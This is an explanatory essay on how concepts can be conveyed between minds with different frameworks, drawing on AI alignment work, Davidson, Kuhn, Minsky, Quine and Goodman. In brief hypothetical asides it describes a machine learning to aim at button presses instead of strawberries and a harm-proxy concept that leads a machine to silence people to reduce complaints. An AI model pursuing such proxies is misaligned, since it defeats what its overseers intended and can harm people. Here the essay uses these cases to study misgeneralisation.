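# Conveying Concepts Between Minds with Different Conceptual Frameworks

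## What does it mean for two minds to share a concept?

A concept is a way of grouping things. Someone who has the concept "strawberry" can tell strawberries from other objects, recognise ones they have never seen, and think about strawberries when none are around. A mind's conceptual framework is the whole set of concepts it uses to represent the world. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call this an "ontology". Two people who grew up in the same language community have similar frameworks, and a word is usually enough to convey a concept between them because the listener already has a similar one. A speaker cannot count on that when the listener is an AI system, an animal or a hypothetical alien. The speaker then needs some other pointer, which is anything that picks out the concept for the listener, such as a set of labelled examples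 or a location inside the listener's own model of the world.

Philosophers have treated the difficulty mainly as a question about translation. It is also a practical problem in AI alignment, because a person who wants a machine to bring something about must first convey what that thing is. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a person who wants a machine to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To convey "strawberry", one helper sets various objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever there is a strawberry on it. The machine sees the same scenes as the helpers but may sort them differently. "Strawberry" separates the scenes with a button press from those without one, but so do "object from a strawberry farm", "object that makes the second helper think of a strawberry" and "anything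 that ends in a press of the button". A plastic strawberry would fit the last two concepts but not the first two.

### Four senses of sharing

Whether the machine now has "the same concept" as its teachers depends on the standard used. The weakest standard is agreement on known cases, which means that speaker and listener sort everything they have both encountered into the same groups. All four of the concepts above meet this standard if the machine and its teachers have not yet seen a plastic strawberry on the pedestal.

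Agreement on new cases is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) similarly distinguishes definitions with no actual counterexamples from those with no possible counterexamples. "The first President of the United States" fits only George Washington, but somebody else could have held the office first. Two minds can likewise agree for years and then disagree about something neither has seen before. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example from developmental psychology. A young child will insist that a tall, thin glass holds more liquid than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour equal amounts into both. The child lacks the adult's concept of volume, but two identical glasses would not have revealed the difference.

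A listener might also sort every fruit correctly and still have nothing inside it that corresponds to "strawberry". For instance, it could track the position of every molecule and work out the label only when asked. So a further standard is that the two minds have corresponding internal variables, meaning that some quantity in the listener's model varies with the speaker's concept closely enough for one to be read from the other. Conveying a concept by pointing to something inside the listener's model requires such a quantity.

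When two people agree in what they say, that is poor evidence that their underlying concepts match. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, built simple models of word meaning from counts of which words occur together. Each model used a different body of text, to represent speakers with different experience. They then kept the dimensions of each model that best reproduced human ratings of how similar two words are. Agreement with the ratings nearly always improved, but the structural match between models did not reliably improve with it. Word-count models are a crude stand-in for minds, but they are enough to show that judgments can agree more closely without the underlying structures becoming more alike.

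People's concepts also differ from one another, more than they realize. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 participants questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Half the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. Participants gave the same answer 88% of the time when asked again, so they were not guessing, yet two people picked at random agreed on only about half of the questions. The researchers estimate that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of its meaning in the population. Participants also overestimated how many others would answer as they did. However, the experiment did not test whether participants could identify finches. People who disagree about what a finch resembles may still agree about which birds are finches, which is enough for most conversations.

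In the last sense, two minds share a concept when they care about the same thing. A listener can understand a goal without adopting it. For example, the listener could recognise every strawberry in any setting, using a variable that exactly matches the speaker's, and still have no inclination to put one on the pedestal.

### Definition by terms, by listing and by pointing

There are three main ways to give someone a concept they lack. An intensional definition states conditions in other terms, as in "a bachelor is an unmarried man". An extensional definition lists the members, as when someone explains "EU country" by naming all of them. An ostensive definition points at instances and leaves the listener to generalise, which is how most children learn "dog".

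Defining a term by other terms works only for a listener who already understands those other terms. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this with an example, retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), of a system that has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to further entries, so the learner stays on what Harnad called a symbolic merry-go-round and never reaches the things the symbols stand for.

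*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues, 2014) calculates how many words a learner must already know to learn the rest of a real dictionary from definitions alone. It draws an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. A reader who knows none of the words in a closed loop of arrows cannot learn them from definitions alone, so the reader must already know at least one word in every loop. The smallest set of words that breaks all the loops is about 1% of the dictionary, and each dictionary has a huge number of different sets of that size that would work. A real learner would need more words, because the calculation leaves out grammar and uses only the first meaning of each word. The figure is still encouraging for a speaker who shares a few hundred words with the listener, but it doesn't help a speaker who shares none.

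Listing has the same weakness. The names "France" and "Portugal" help only a listener who knows which countries they refer to, and a speaker who presents the members themselves instead of naming them is pointing rather than listing. A list also has to be complete, which is impossible for strawberries because new ones grow every year.

People often put an everyday concept into words only after they already have it. The story goes that Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man. Plato then added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. He changed the definition rather than accept the chicken as human because he already had a concept of a human being, learned from examples, by which to judge it. "Featherless biped" happened to separate humans from everything else one was likely to meet in Athens, but it failed on a new case, the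 plucked chicken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that nothing in the logic of ostensive definition, or definition by pointing, supports Bertrand Russell's conclusion that all verbal definitions lead back to ostensive ones. In its example, someone looks at a branch and says "let the insect on that branch be called Charlie". There may be many insects on the branch, but if the speaker can see only one, the name attaches to that one. A listener with sharper eyes would see several candidates. Pointing requires no shared words, but both parties must divide up the scene in roughly the same way, and even then many generalisations fit the same examples.

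### Tools for comparing two minds

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a standard mathematical set-up for these questions, in which two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models contain observables, which both agents can perceive or measure, and latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that an agent posits to explain its observations. For example, the rolls of a loaded die are observables. Alice may explain them by a latent variable for the die's bias, while Bob explains them by the exact position of a lead weight inside it. The two can assign the same probability to every possible series of rolls even though their latent variables are different.

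Are Alice's and Bob's variables nonetheless translations of each other? The position of the weight settles the bias, but several positions may produce the same bias, so translation works in one direction only. The measure for this is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty in bits that on average remains about Y for someone who knows X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y|x)

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero exactly when X determines Y. Suppose a bowl holds two strawberries, two cherries and four limes, and let Y be the speaker's variable, "strawberry or not". If the listener's variable X records only colour, a green fruit is certainly not a strawberry, but a red one has an even chance of being one, which is one bit of uncertainty. Half the fruits are red, so H(Y|X) is half a bit. If X records the species instead, H(Y|X) is zero, and the speaker's concept can be recovered from the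 listener's. The listener's concept can't be recovered from the speaker's, because "not a strawberry" doesn't distinguish cherries from limes, and H(X|Y) is about 0.69 bits.

Learning from examples also requires a prior, the weight an agent gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a listener starts with 80% on "the button means red fruit" and 20% on "the button means strawberry". The teacher then shows three positive examples, drawn at random from whatever the concept covers, and all three are strawberries. If half of all red fruits are strawberries, the chance of drawing three is one in eight under "red fruit" and 100% under "strawberry". The listener's confidence in "strawberry" therefore rises from 20% to 67%.

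The formula limits what examples can teach in two ways. No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, so examples cannot teach a concept that is missing from the listener's hypotheses. And when two hypotheses make the examples equally probable, as "strawberry" and "thing that looks like a strawberry to the teacher" do here, the examples don't change the ratio of their probabilities.

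Where should a prior come from? One answer is to favour simplicity, and description length makes simplicity measurable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares a random thousand-digit number with a string of one thousand 9s. Both have a thousand digits, but "one thousand 9s in a row" describes the second completely in about twenty-five characters, whereas the random number has no complete description much shorter than itself. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a fixed reference computer U print it:

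K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The universal prior, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives a hypothesis of description length K a weight of 2 to the power of minus K. A 10-bit hypothesis gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one, and every computable hypothesis gets a weight above zero, which avoids the problem with zeros. The same weighting can be applied to data. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the probability of some data x as the sum, over all programs whose output begins with x, of 2 to the power of minus the program's length. No computer can carry out that sum in full, so the universal prior describes an ideal learner that real ones can only approximate.

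The ideal learner's total prediction error has a guaranteed bound. If a deterministic process with description length K generates the data, the probabilities the learner gives to wrong next symbols add up, over an infinite future, to at most K times the natural logarithm of 2, which is less than 14 for a 20-bit process. But as the *Treatise* notes, the learner can predict well without identifying the true process. In the strawberry example, the bound guarantees agreement on new cases of the kind the process goes on to produce, but not that the variables correspond.

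Description length also depends on the reference computer, which matters for minds with different frameworks. Switching computers lengthens a description by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that lets the new computer run the old one's code. The *Treatise* assumes that the interpreter between "natural" computers is short, but concedes that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". A conceptual framework is a little like a reference computer. "Strawberry" is one short word in a human framework but might need a very long description in a framework built around molecules, so a listener with that framework who favours short hypotheses would consider it late.

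### Aligning concepts before values

In a 2024 paper, Rane and colleagues propose research on aligning concepts between people and AI systems. They argue that this must come before any attempt to align values, the focus of most work on AI alignment, because a statement of values is made of concepts. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned the label "wolf" from pictures of wolves in snow and associated it with the snow. They suggest tying words to sight, touch and other senses, then refining the match between human and AI concepts through interaction, as people do in conversation.

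Rane and colleagues do not quite settle which kind of sharing they want. Their goal is for talking with an AI system to be functionally equivalent to talking with a person, which is a test of agreement on cases. They also hold that mutual understanding should rest on shared conceptual structure and not on linguistic performance, which requires corresponding variables. A system could agree with people on cases without having variables that correspond to theirs.

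A formal companion paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), argues for putting concepts first. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what someone wants from what they do. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery leads through a building she does not realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food. In simulated mazes of this kind, a program that inferred only preferences made that mistake with high confidence, while a program that also inferred how the person understood the maze got the preferences right. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% judged the difficult case correctly, and at least 98% did so in each of the other three.

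That is good evidence that an observer who ignores how people represent a situation will misread their values, but weaker evidence that the observer must share the representation. The successful program already represented the unlocked buildings, and it added a model of someone who didn't know about them. Alice's trouble is also closer to ordinary ignorance than to a missing concept, since she presumably knows what an unlocked door is. The program also inferred her concepts and values together, from the same few walks through the maze, rather than working out her concepts first.

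## Could a mind have concepts that can never be translated into ours?

The observer who misread Alice's trip to the restaurant had the necessary concepts and was missing only a fact about what she knew. A mind whose concepts have no counterpart in ours would be a much harder case. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind is possible. If it isn't, people could in principle talk with anything they could recognise as a thinker. If it is, an AI system or an alien might have concepts that nobody could explain to a human, and we might be equally unable to explain ours to it.

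### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a wholly alien conceptual framework makes no sense. One of his targets was the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that Hopi and English contain such different pictures of the world that the two cannot "be calibrated". Davidson points out that Whorf explained the Hopi picture in English. His own argument has three premises:

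1. Two minds have different frameworks only if their languages do not translate into each other.
2. Nothing counts as a language unless we could translate it.
3. We can translate people's speech only if we assume that they agree with us about most things.

If frameworks go with languages and every language is translatable, nobody has a completely untranslatable framework. Davidson uses the point about agreement to answer the milder claim that only part of a language might resist translation.

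Davidson argues that if frameworks were separate from languages, a mind would have one set of categories and its language would impose another, and we would have to ask which took priority. He therefore identifies a framework with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so French and English speakers can share a framework.

Davidson's argument depends mainly on the claim that every language is translatable, and he does not want to make that true by definition. He therefore looks for a test of what a language is that doesn't mention translation, and finds two candidates. The first is that a language organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things in the world. If we can recognise those things, the language is already a good deal like ours. The second is that a language fits the world,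 or fits experience. Davidson argues that a set of sentences that fits all possible experience is just a set of true sentences. An alien framework would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable".

He doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski proposed that a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence s of that language, a statement of this form:

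s is true if and only if p

Here p is a translation of s into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. For an untranslatable language, we would have nothing to substitute for p.

In Davidson's view, an interpreter doesn't help either. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian. Our only evidence that they are "translating" it would be our own translation of Saturnian, and we might begin to doubt that translation.

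The premise about agreement starts from an everyday case. A ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with one mast in a different place. The companion may have misjudged the mast, or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. An interpreter of an unknown language has this problem with every sentence, and can start only by assuming that the speakers are right about most of what is around them. Davidson calls this assumption charity. Even then, the interpreter can attribute any remaining mismatch to a different belief or to a different concept, and no evidence forces the choice. Davidson thinks that if we cannot make sense of saying that frameworks differ, we cannot make sense of saying that they are the same either, so he doesn't conclude that all speakers share one framework.

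Davidson objects to the idea of a whole mind full of concepts we cannot translate, but he accepts that we may be unable to translate a single concept. One language may contain a predicate that nothing in another language matches, and we can say so clearly because the sentences around it translate well.

### Minds that know more than we can learn

The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with an example that Edward (2009) examines in detail in *Nagel on Conceivability*. People with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand some truths, because they could never learn the concepts involved. Nagel then supposes that there are beings who stand to us as we stand to those people. He sees nothing incoherent in this, and if he is right, there could be truths that we could never understand.

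Edward objects that Nagel has only explained why the view is attractive and never discusses Davidson's argument against it, the one from Tarski. Edward also offers Davidson a way to accept the superior beings. A child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player has resigned, and the players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word of the explanation but can't follow it and never will. A truth can therefore be expressible in someone's language and still be beyond that person's understanding. Superior beings might likewise state their truths in English sentences that no human would understand.

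This saves Davidson's claim about languages, but it does little to help a speaker who wants to convey something. It also covers only ideas that can be built from concepts we already have, and Nagel's imagined people seem to lack some of the concepts they would need.

In Nagel's example, translation may also work in only one direction, a possibility Davidson expressly set aside. Adults understand nine-year-olds well. Superior beings might likewise translate everything we say and still have sentences that we could not translate. Similarly, someone who knows a fruit's species knows whether it is a strawberry, but someone told only that it is not a strawberry does not know its species. Tarski's condition does not obviously exclude this, since the beings could state a theory of truth for both languages in their own. Davidson could still ask how we would know that their extra sentences meant anything.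 But nine-year-olds have some evidence about adults, because they can see without any translation that adults' predictions come true and their bridges stay up. Since adults and children can also talk about many things together, the example supports only a partial failure of translation.

### Theories without a common measure

The best-known claims of partial failure come from the history of science. In 1962 the historian Thomas Kuhn called successive scientific theories "incommensurable", a term from geometry for lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the idea to Kuhn's time as a graduate student, when passages of Aristotle's physics struck him as nonsense. They made sense once he understood that Aristotle's word for "motion" covered growth, decay and other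 kinds of change as well as change of place.

*The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn 1990) gives a later and more exact version, which concerns words for kinds of thing, such as "dog" or "gold". Kuhn holds that two such kinds cannot share members unless one includes the other. All dogs are animals, for example, but no dog is a cat. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. A follower of Ptolemy couldn't add the Copernican kind to the old list, because the two kinds overlap and neither contains the other. They would have to rebuild that part of the classification before they could state the claim that planets travel around the sun.

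Kuhn borrows a more everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. French has no sentence that is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true. Depending on the mat, a French speaker would say *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*. Joining the words with "or" does not give an exact translation, because *tapis* also covers carpets that no English speaker would call mats.

Davidson remarked that Kuhn describes the old theories in modern English, which suggests that they are translatable. Kuhn answers that a historian who explains an old theory is teaching its vocabulary. The process "produces bilinguals, not translators", and a bilingual has to remember which vocabulary is in use. Kuhn's earlier *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982) makes the same distinction, arguing that an old theory can and must be interpreted in a later language, but that translating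 it is neither possible nor necessary. The philosopher Howard Sankey adds that Davidson mistook which languages were at issue. Translation fails between two limited technical vocabularies, and that failure can be described in ordinary English, which is distinct from both.

Kuhn also rejects the idea that a framework goes with a language. He describes a framework as a part of the mind that a creature needs before it can have beliefs, and he thinks animals have one. If so, two minds could have different frameworks even if neither could speak, and translation would be the wrong test. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) likewise argues that alternative frameworks might exist even if every language were translatable. Tying frameworks to languages seems to me the weakest point in Davidson's argument when the other mind is an animal or an image classifier, since both sort things into categories without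 using language.

None of this shows a total failure of translation. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) holds that Kuhn's later account has little in common with his first, which treated whole scientific traditions as incommensurable, while McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local from the start. On either reading, the later Kuhn and Davidson both accept that translation can fail locally while mostly succeeding. People can still compare theories where it fails, because terms that differ in meaning may refer to the same thing, as *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* notes. For example, followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus could both point to Mars and see whose prediction was closer.

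On Kuhn's account, a speaker may still be able to teach a concept that has no translation. The listener has to learn it as a child or a historian would. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that pointing can settle what a word refers to, and his doubts apply to this kind of teaching too.

### Minsky's case for shared ideas

Davidson argues from what we could recognise as a language. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argues instead from what any mind would be likely to discover. His essay *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) gives two reasons to expect common ground, though he calls his arguments very weak.

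One reason is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Minsky thinks that managing them requires the concepts of a thing and a goal, and some way of deciding what caused what. He argues that aliens who perceived scenes as seamless wholes could not learn from experience. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a creature that did not group features into objects would never meet the same situation twice.

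The other reason is what Minsky calls the sparseness principle: when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. He and his student Daniel Bobrow tested very small Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a short table of rules for reading and writing symbols. They listed the possible rule tables one by one and ran the first few thousand. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Machines that do something similar but not identical to counting must exist further down the list, but Minsky infers that they are so much more complicated that a mind would find ordinary counting long before them.

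Arithmetic is also hard to alter. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4. Two plus two must then be something else, say 5, which makes 5 an even number and forces changes to all the others. The result is ordinary arithmetic with the numbers renamed. Or suppose that 139 and 145 are the same number. Then 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but they wouldn't work for keeping track of a flock of sheep. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic or enormously complicated, and that this is why people can communicate so exactly about numbers.

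The result depends on the choice of notation, as description length does, and a few thousand machines are a small sample. Lengthening a string by one is also only a small part of arithmetic. The argument that arithmetic resists small changes doesn't depend on the notation, and I find it more convincing.

Minsky hopes that this argument extends beyond numbers to ideas useful for trade, such as utility, and perhaps to objects, goals and memory. But he concedes that "at some point sparseness has to fail", because complicated things have many variants. He also warns that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us, but it relies on complex machinery in the brain and might astonish an alien. The argument may also apply only to minds at a fairly early stage, which still worry about survival and control of their surroundings. Beings far beyond that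 stage might have concerns we could not understand.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a fellowship paper from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, suggests that some types of concept are more likely to be alien than others. It predicts that an advanced AI system that has learned to recognise dogs or chairs will keep using roughly the features people use, because there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog. It predicts alien concepts in fundamental physics and new mathematics, where humans keep replacing their own concepts with better ones, and in specialised activities, because nobody would think of the concept "pawn" without first having the game of chess. These are conjectures, which researchers can test by comparing the concepts of separately trained systems. They fit Minsky's argument quite well if the arithmetic he expects minds to share is elementary.

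### Alien content that we could still use

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think AI systems could have concepts we lack and that we could still communicate with them. In their main example, lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. Investigators give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and other data. The system identifies a crucial factor and gives some instances of it: certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. There may be no word or phrase in any human language for what these have in common.

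Davidson could accept that example, because the system is still sorting familiar things into a category. In a more extreme example from Cappelen and Dever, an AI system that draws maps is free to redesign its methods. It stops using ordinary geometry, mixes spatial relations with political ones, and ends up with something that nobody can read or even recognise as a map. They give two reasons why Davidson's method might fail on such a system. An interpreter might see that its behaviour was intelligent but have no matching categories. Or the method might not apply at all, because it works by attributing beliefs and desires, and the system might have neither.

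Cappelen and Dever propose two ways to communicate without translation. One is to find some content of ours that corresponds to the alien content without being equivalent to it. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they don't mean the same thing, but a listener who treats one as the other will understand well enough. The other way is to adopt the alien concept. We might introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever makes the system's red light flash. We want the word to mean the property itself, because if it only means "whatever makes the light flash", we have learned almost nothing. A layperson's word can mean what experts mean by it because the layperson defers to them, but Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can defer to a machine in the same way.

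To find out, we would have to know what gives the system's outputs their meaning, and that may be alien too. On one theory, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. The outputs of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, might get their meaning from something quite different, such as how a web archive extracted and stored its training text. So an English sentence from such a system might not mean what it would if a person wrote it.

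Cappelen and Dever limit what can count as meaning by asking what meanings are for. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so a society without money could have one if its barter slowed down, but not because everyone needed a haircut. Likewise, a feature of a machine can give its outputs meaning only if those meanings serve some of the purposes that meanings serve for us, such as helping to explain or assess what the machine does. The position of a pet rock's quartz crystals doesn't make the rock mean "it's snowing," because that meaning would serve no such purpose.

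This is a reasonable test, but their optimism about communication goes beyond their evidence. Their worked examples of finding a corresponding content come from rival philosophical theories of human language, all held by humans. They admit that the purposes of content might differ between us and a machine, in which case we would have to look for common ground at a still more abstract level and might not find any.

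Cappelen and Dever discuss Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by inaction, let one come to harm. Nobody can give that rule to a system that has no concept of harm. They suggest looking in the system for a concept whose content depends on facts about human flourishing. Such a concept might still differ from the concept of harm in dangerous ways. For instance, a concept that tracked people's complaints would depend on how well their lives were going, but a machine could reduce complaints by preventing people from speaking.

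### What would count as evidence

In the falling-lifespans case, Davidson would look for surrounding agreement. If investigators can mostly follow how the system sorts patients, birds and weather, they have grounds for saying that it has one category they lack. If they could make sense of nothing it did, he would say that they had no grounds for crediting it with concepts at all. Kuhn would look for a category that cuts across existing kinds, covering some diseases and some weather but not all of either, and that investigators learned to apply but still could not paraphrase.

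Minsky's argument about simple ideas can be tested. It would be supported if larger searches, in several notations, kept finding the same few processes, and weakened if they found a very simple process that resembled counting but differed from it. Nagel's possibility is harder to confirm, because investigators who failed for decades to learn the category might lack the capacity or might just have been taught poorly. Cappelen and Dever would ask what the output does, for example whether acting on it lengthens lives.

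An unexplained category might also be an accident of the data rather than a concept. Investigators could check this without understanding the category. They could ask the system to flag cases in a community whose records it had never seen, then wait to see whether lifespans fell there too.

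## Can pointing at examples fix what a word means?

Kuhn's historian can teach the vocabulary of an old theory through examples, and can also explain it in a language the student already knows. A speaker who shares no words with the listener has only the examples. Ludwig Wittgenstein, W. V. Quine and Nelson Goodman each argued, for different reasons, that examples leave the meaning of a word open. Yet children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must bring something that narrows the possible meanings.

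### Wittgenstein's two nuts

*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) begins with St Augustine's memory of learning to speak. Adults named an object and moved towards it, and the young Augustine worked out what they meant from their faces, eyes and tone of voice. Wittgenstein thinks this describes the child as if he were a visitor to a foreign country, who already has a language and lacks only the local words.

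If someone points at two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'," the listener may take "two" as the name of that particular group of nuts. The same problem arises with other kinds of words. If a speaker introduces a person's name by pointing, a listener could take it for the name of a colour, or even of a point of the compass. In his teaching in the 1930s, Wittgenstein gave the example of someone who points to a pencil and says, "This is tove." The word might mean "pencil", "round", "wood", "one" or "hard".

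The speaker could say "this number is called 'two'", but that helps only a listener who already understands "number". Similarly, "this is the king" teaches a newcomer the name of a chess piece only if the newcomer knows what it is to play a game with pieces. Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, makes the general point that naming cannot be the foundation of the ability to use language, because it presupposes too much of that ability.

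Wittgenstein still allows that pointing can help explain a word. People can misread verbal definitions too, and a speaker can tell how a listener has understood a word by watching how the listener goes on to use it. Someone who calls the next pair of apples "two" has probably understood. But this check works only if a wrong reading leads to a wrong use that the speaker notices, and Quine described wrong readings that never lead to one.

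### Quine's rabbit

In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the speaker might have meant "food", "let's go hunting" or, if rabbits are an omen, "there will be a storm tonight". The linguist can test those guesses by waiting for a rabbit that nobody wants to eat, or a storm with no rabbit around, and noting whether the speaker says "gavagai".

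"Undetached rabbit part" and "momentary stage of a rabbit" are harder to rule out. Whenever a whole rabbit is present, so are its undetached parts and its current stage, and anyone who points at one points at the others. The linguist might point to the ear, then the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour the whole rabbit. But the question depends on the linguist's translation of the words for "is the same as", which could instead mean "belongs with". An ear belongs with a foot, so "yes" would also be correct if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Because a change in one translation can make up for a change in another, Quine concludes that incompatible translations can fit everything the speakers say and do, a situation called underdetermination.

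Quine later gave a more general argument that uses what he called proxy functions. A proxy function gives every object a partner, which may be the object itself, so that no two objects have the same partner. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, works through this one:

f(London) = Mount Everest
f(Mount Everest) = the moon
f(the moon) = London
f(x) = x for everything else

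We can now reinterpret the whole language so that each name refers to the partner of the thing it used to refer to, and each predicate is true of the partners of the things it used to be true of. London's partner is Mount Everest, so "London" now refers to Mount Everest. Since "is foggy" is now true only of the partners of foggy things, "London is foggy" is still true exactly when London is foggy. The moon's partner is London, so "the moon is round" is now about London, but it is still true exactly when the moon is round. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. Two people could therefore agree on every sentence they ever uttered while one used the ordinary interpretation and the other used this one.

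In *Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences*, Greimann (2021) traces the argument to the logician Gottlob Frege. The numeral "5" could refer to Julius Caesar, and arithmetic would stay true as long as what all its other terms refer to changed to match. So even if Minsky is right that any mind would discover the same arithmetic, that agreement would not show that two minds' numerals refer to the same objects.

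Reynolds objects that the two interpretations are not equally well supported. If we learned that Mount Everest had never existed, we would still say that London is foggy, but we would stop accepting that London's partner is the partner of a foggy place. Quine's defenders could repair the function by making London its own partner if Mount Everest does not exist. Reynolds replies that the reinterpreted sentence would still imply more than the original, namely that London has a partner.

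Quine may therefore not have proved that reference is indeterminate. The question matters less to a speaker who mainly wants the listener to use a word correctly, because a listener whose words all referred to partners would still say "rabbit" whenever we would, including in new situations.

### Goodman's "grue" and the number of possible concepts

Goodman's example, from the 1950s, causes more practical trouble because the two readings eventually apply to different objects. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a teacher who explains "green" by holding up emeralds is also showing examples of "grue". From 2100, the listener might call newly mined sapphires "green" but not newly mined emeralds. The same can happen with words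 for animals. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) mentions a meaning for "dog" that covers dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed after it.

Whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. Goodman showed this by defining "bleen", which is "grue" with blue and green swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" is the word that needs a date. Description length also depends on the starting language, because a reference computer with "grue" and "bleen" built in needs a longer program for "green" than for "grue".

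Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a record of use in past predictions. People have made many predictions with "green" and none with "grue". That settles which word to use among people who share a history, but it helps little with a listener who has a different one.

Concepts like "grue" also vastly outnumber ordinary ones. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) counts the possible concepts. If n yes-or-no features describe an object, there are 2^n possible kinds of object. A concept either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^(2^n) concepts.

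| Features | Kinds of object | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 2 to the power of about 1.1 trillion |

Forty yes-or-no features amount to five bytes of data, far less than a photograph contains.

A listener who gives all these concepts equal weight cannot generalise at all. Each time the teacher says whether a new kind of object falls under the word, the listener can rule out half the remaining concepts. But exactly half of those left include any given kind the listener has not yet seen, so the listener learns nothing about a kind until the teacher presents it. With 40 features, learning the word this way would take over a trillion examples.

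Learning becomes manageable when the learner considers fewer concepts. In an example Yudkowsky takes from a machine learning textbook, a program learns which days are good for tennis. Sky, temperature, humidity and wind combine into 24 kinds of day, which gives 16,777,216 possible concepts. The program considers only rules that, for each feature, either require a particular value or ignore the feature, plus one rule that rejects every day. That leaves 109 concepts. With 40 yes-or-no features, a learner restricted in this way could find the right rule with about 64 examples, if each example eliminated half the remaining rules. But the restriction also prevents the program from ever learning "sunny or warm", which is not among its rules. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", meaning that a learner excludes far more concepts before seeing any evidence than it later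 excludes using the evidence.

### What might narrow the choice

Quine's practical rule for translators was that a short expression probably refers to something that lasts, is fairly uniform and moves as a whole against its background. This rule favours "rabbit" over "rabbit part". Quine thought translators were right to use it, but that they impose it on the language without evidence that the speakers follow it.

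People seem to share the preference behind the rule. According to Greimann, Quine himself held that humans have an inborn tendency, which he called "bodymindedness", to divide the world into bodies. Xu and Tenenbaum cite a 1988 experiment in which three-year-olds took a new word to refer to a whole object rather than a conspicuous part of it. If speaker and listener both have this tendency, the rule will usually give the right answer, even if Quine is correct that nothing in the evidence justifies it. Minsky's argument that any learner must group features into objects is some reason to expect the same tendency in other minds, but it doesn't imply that they would pick out the same objects.

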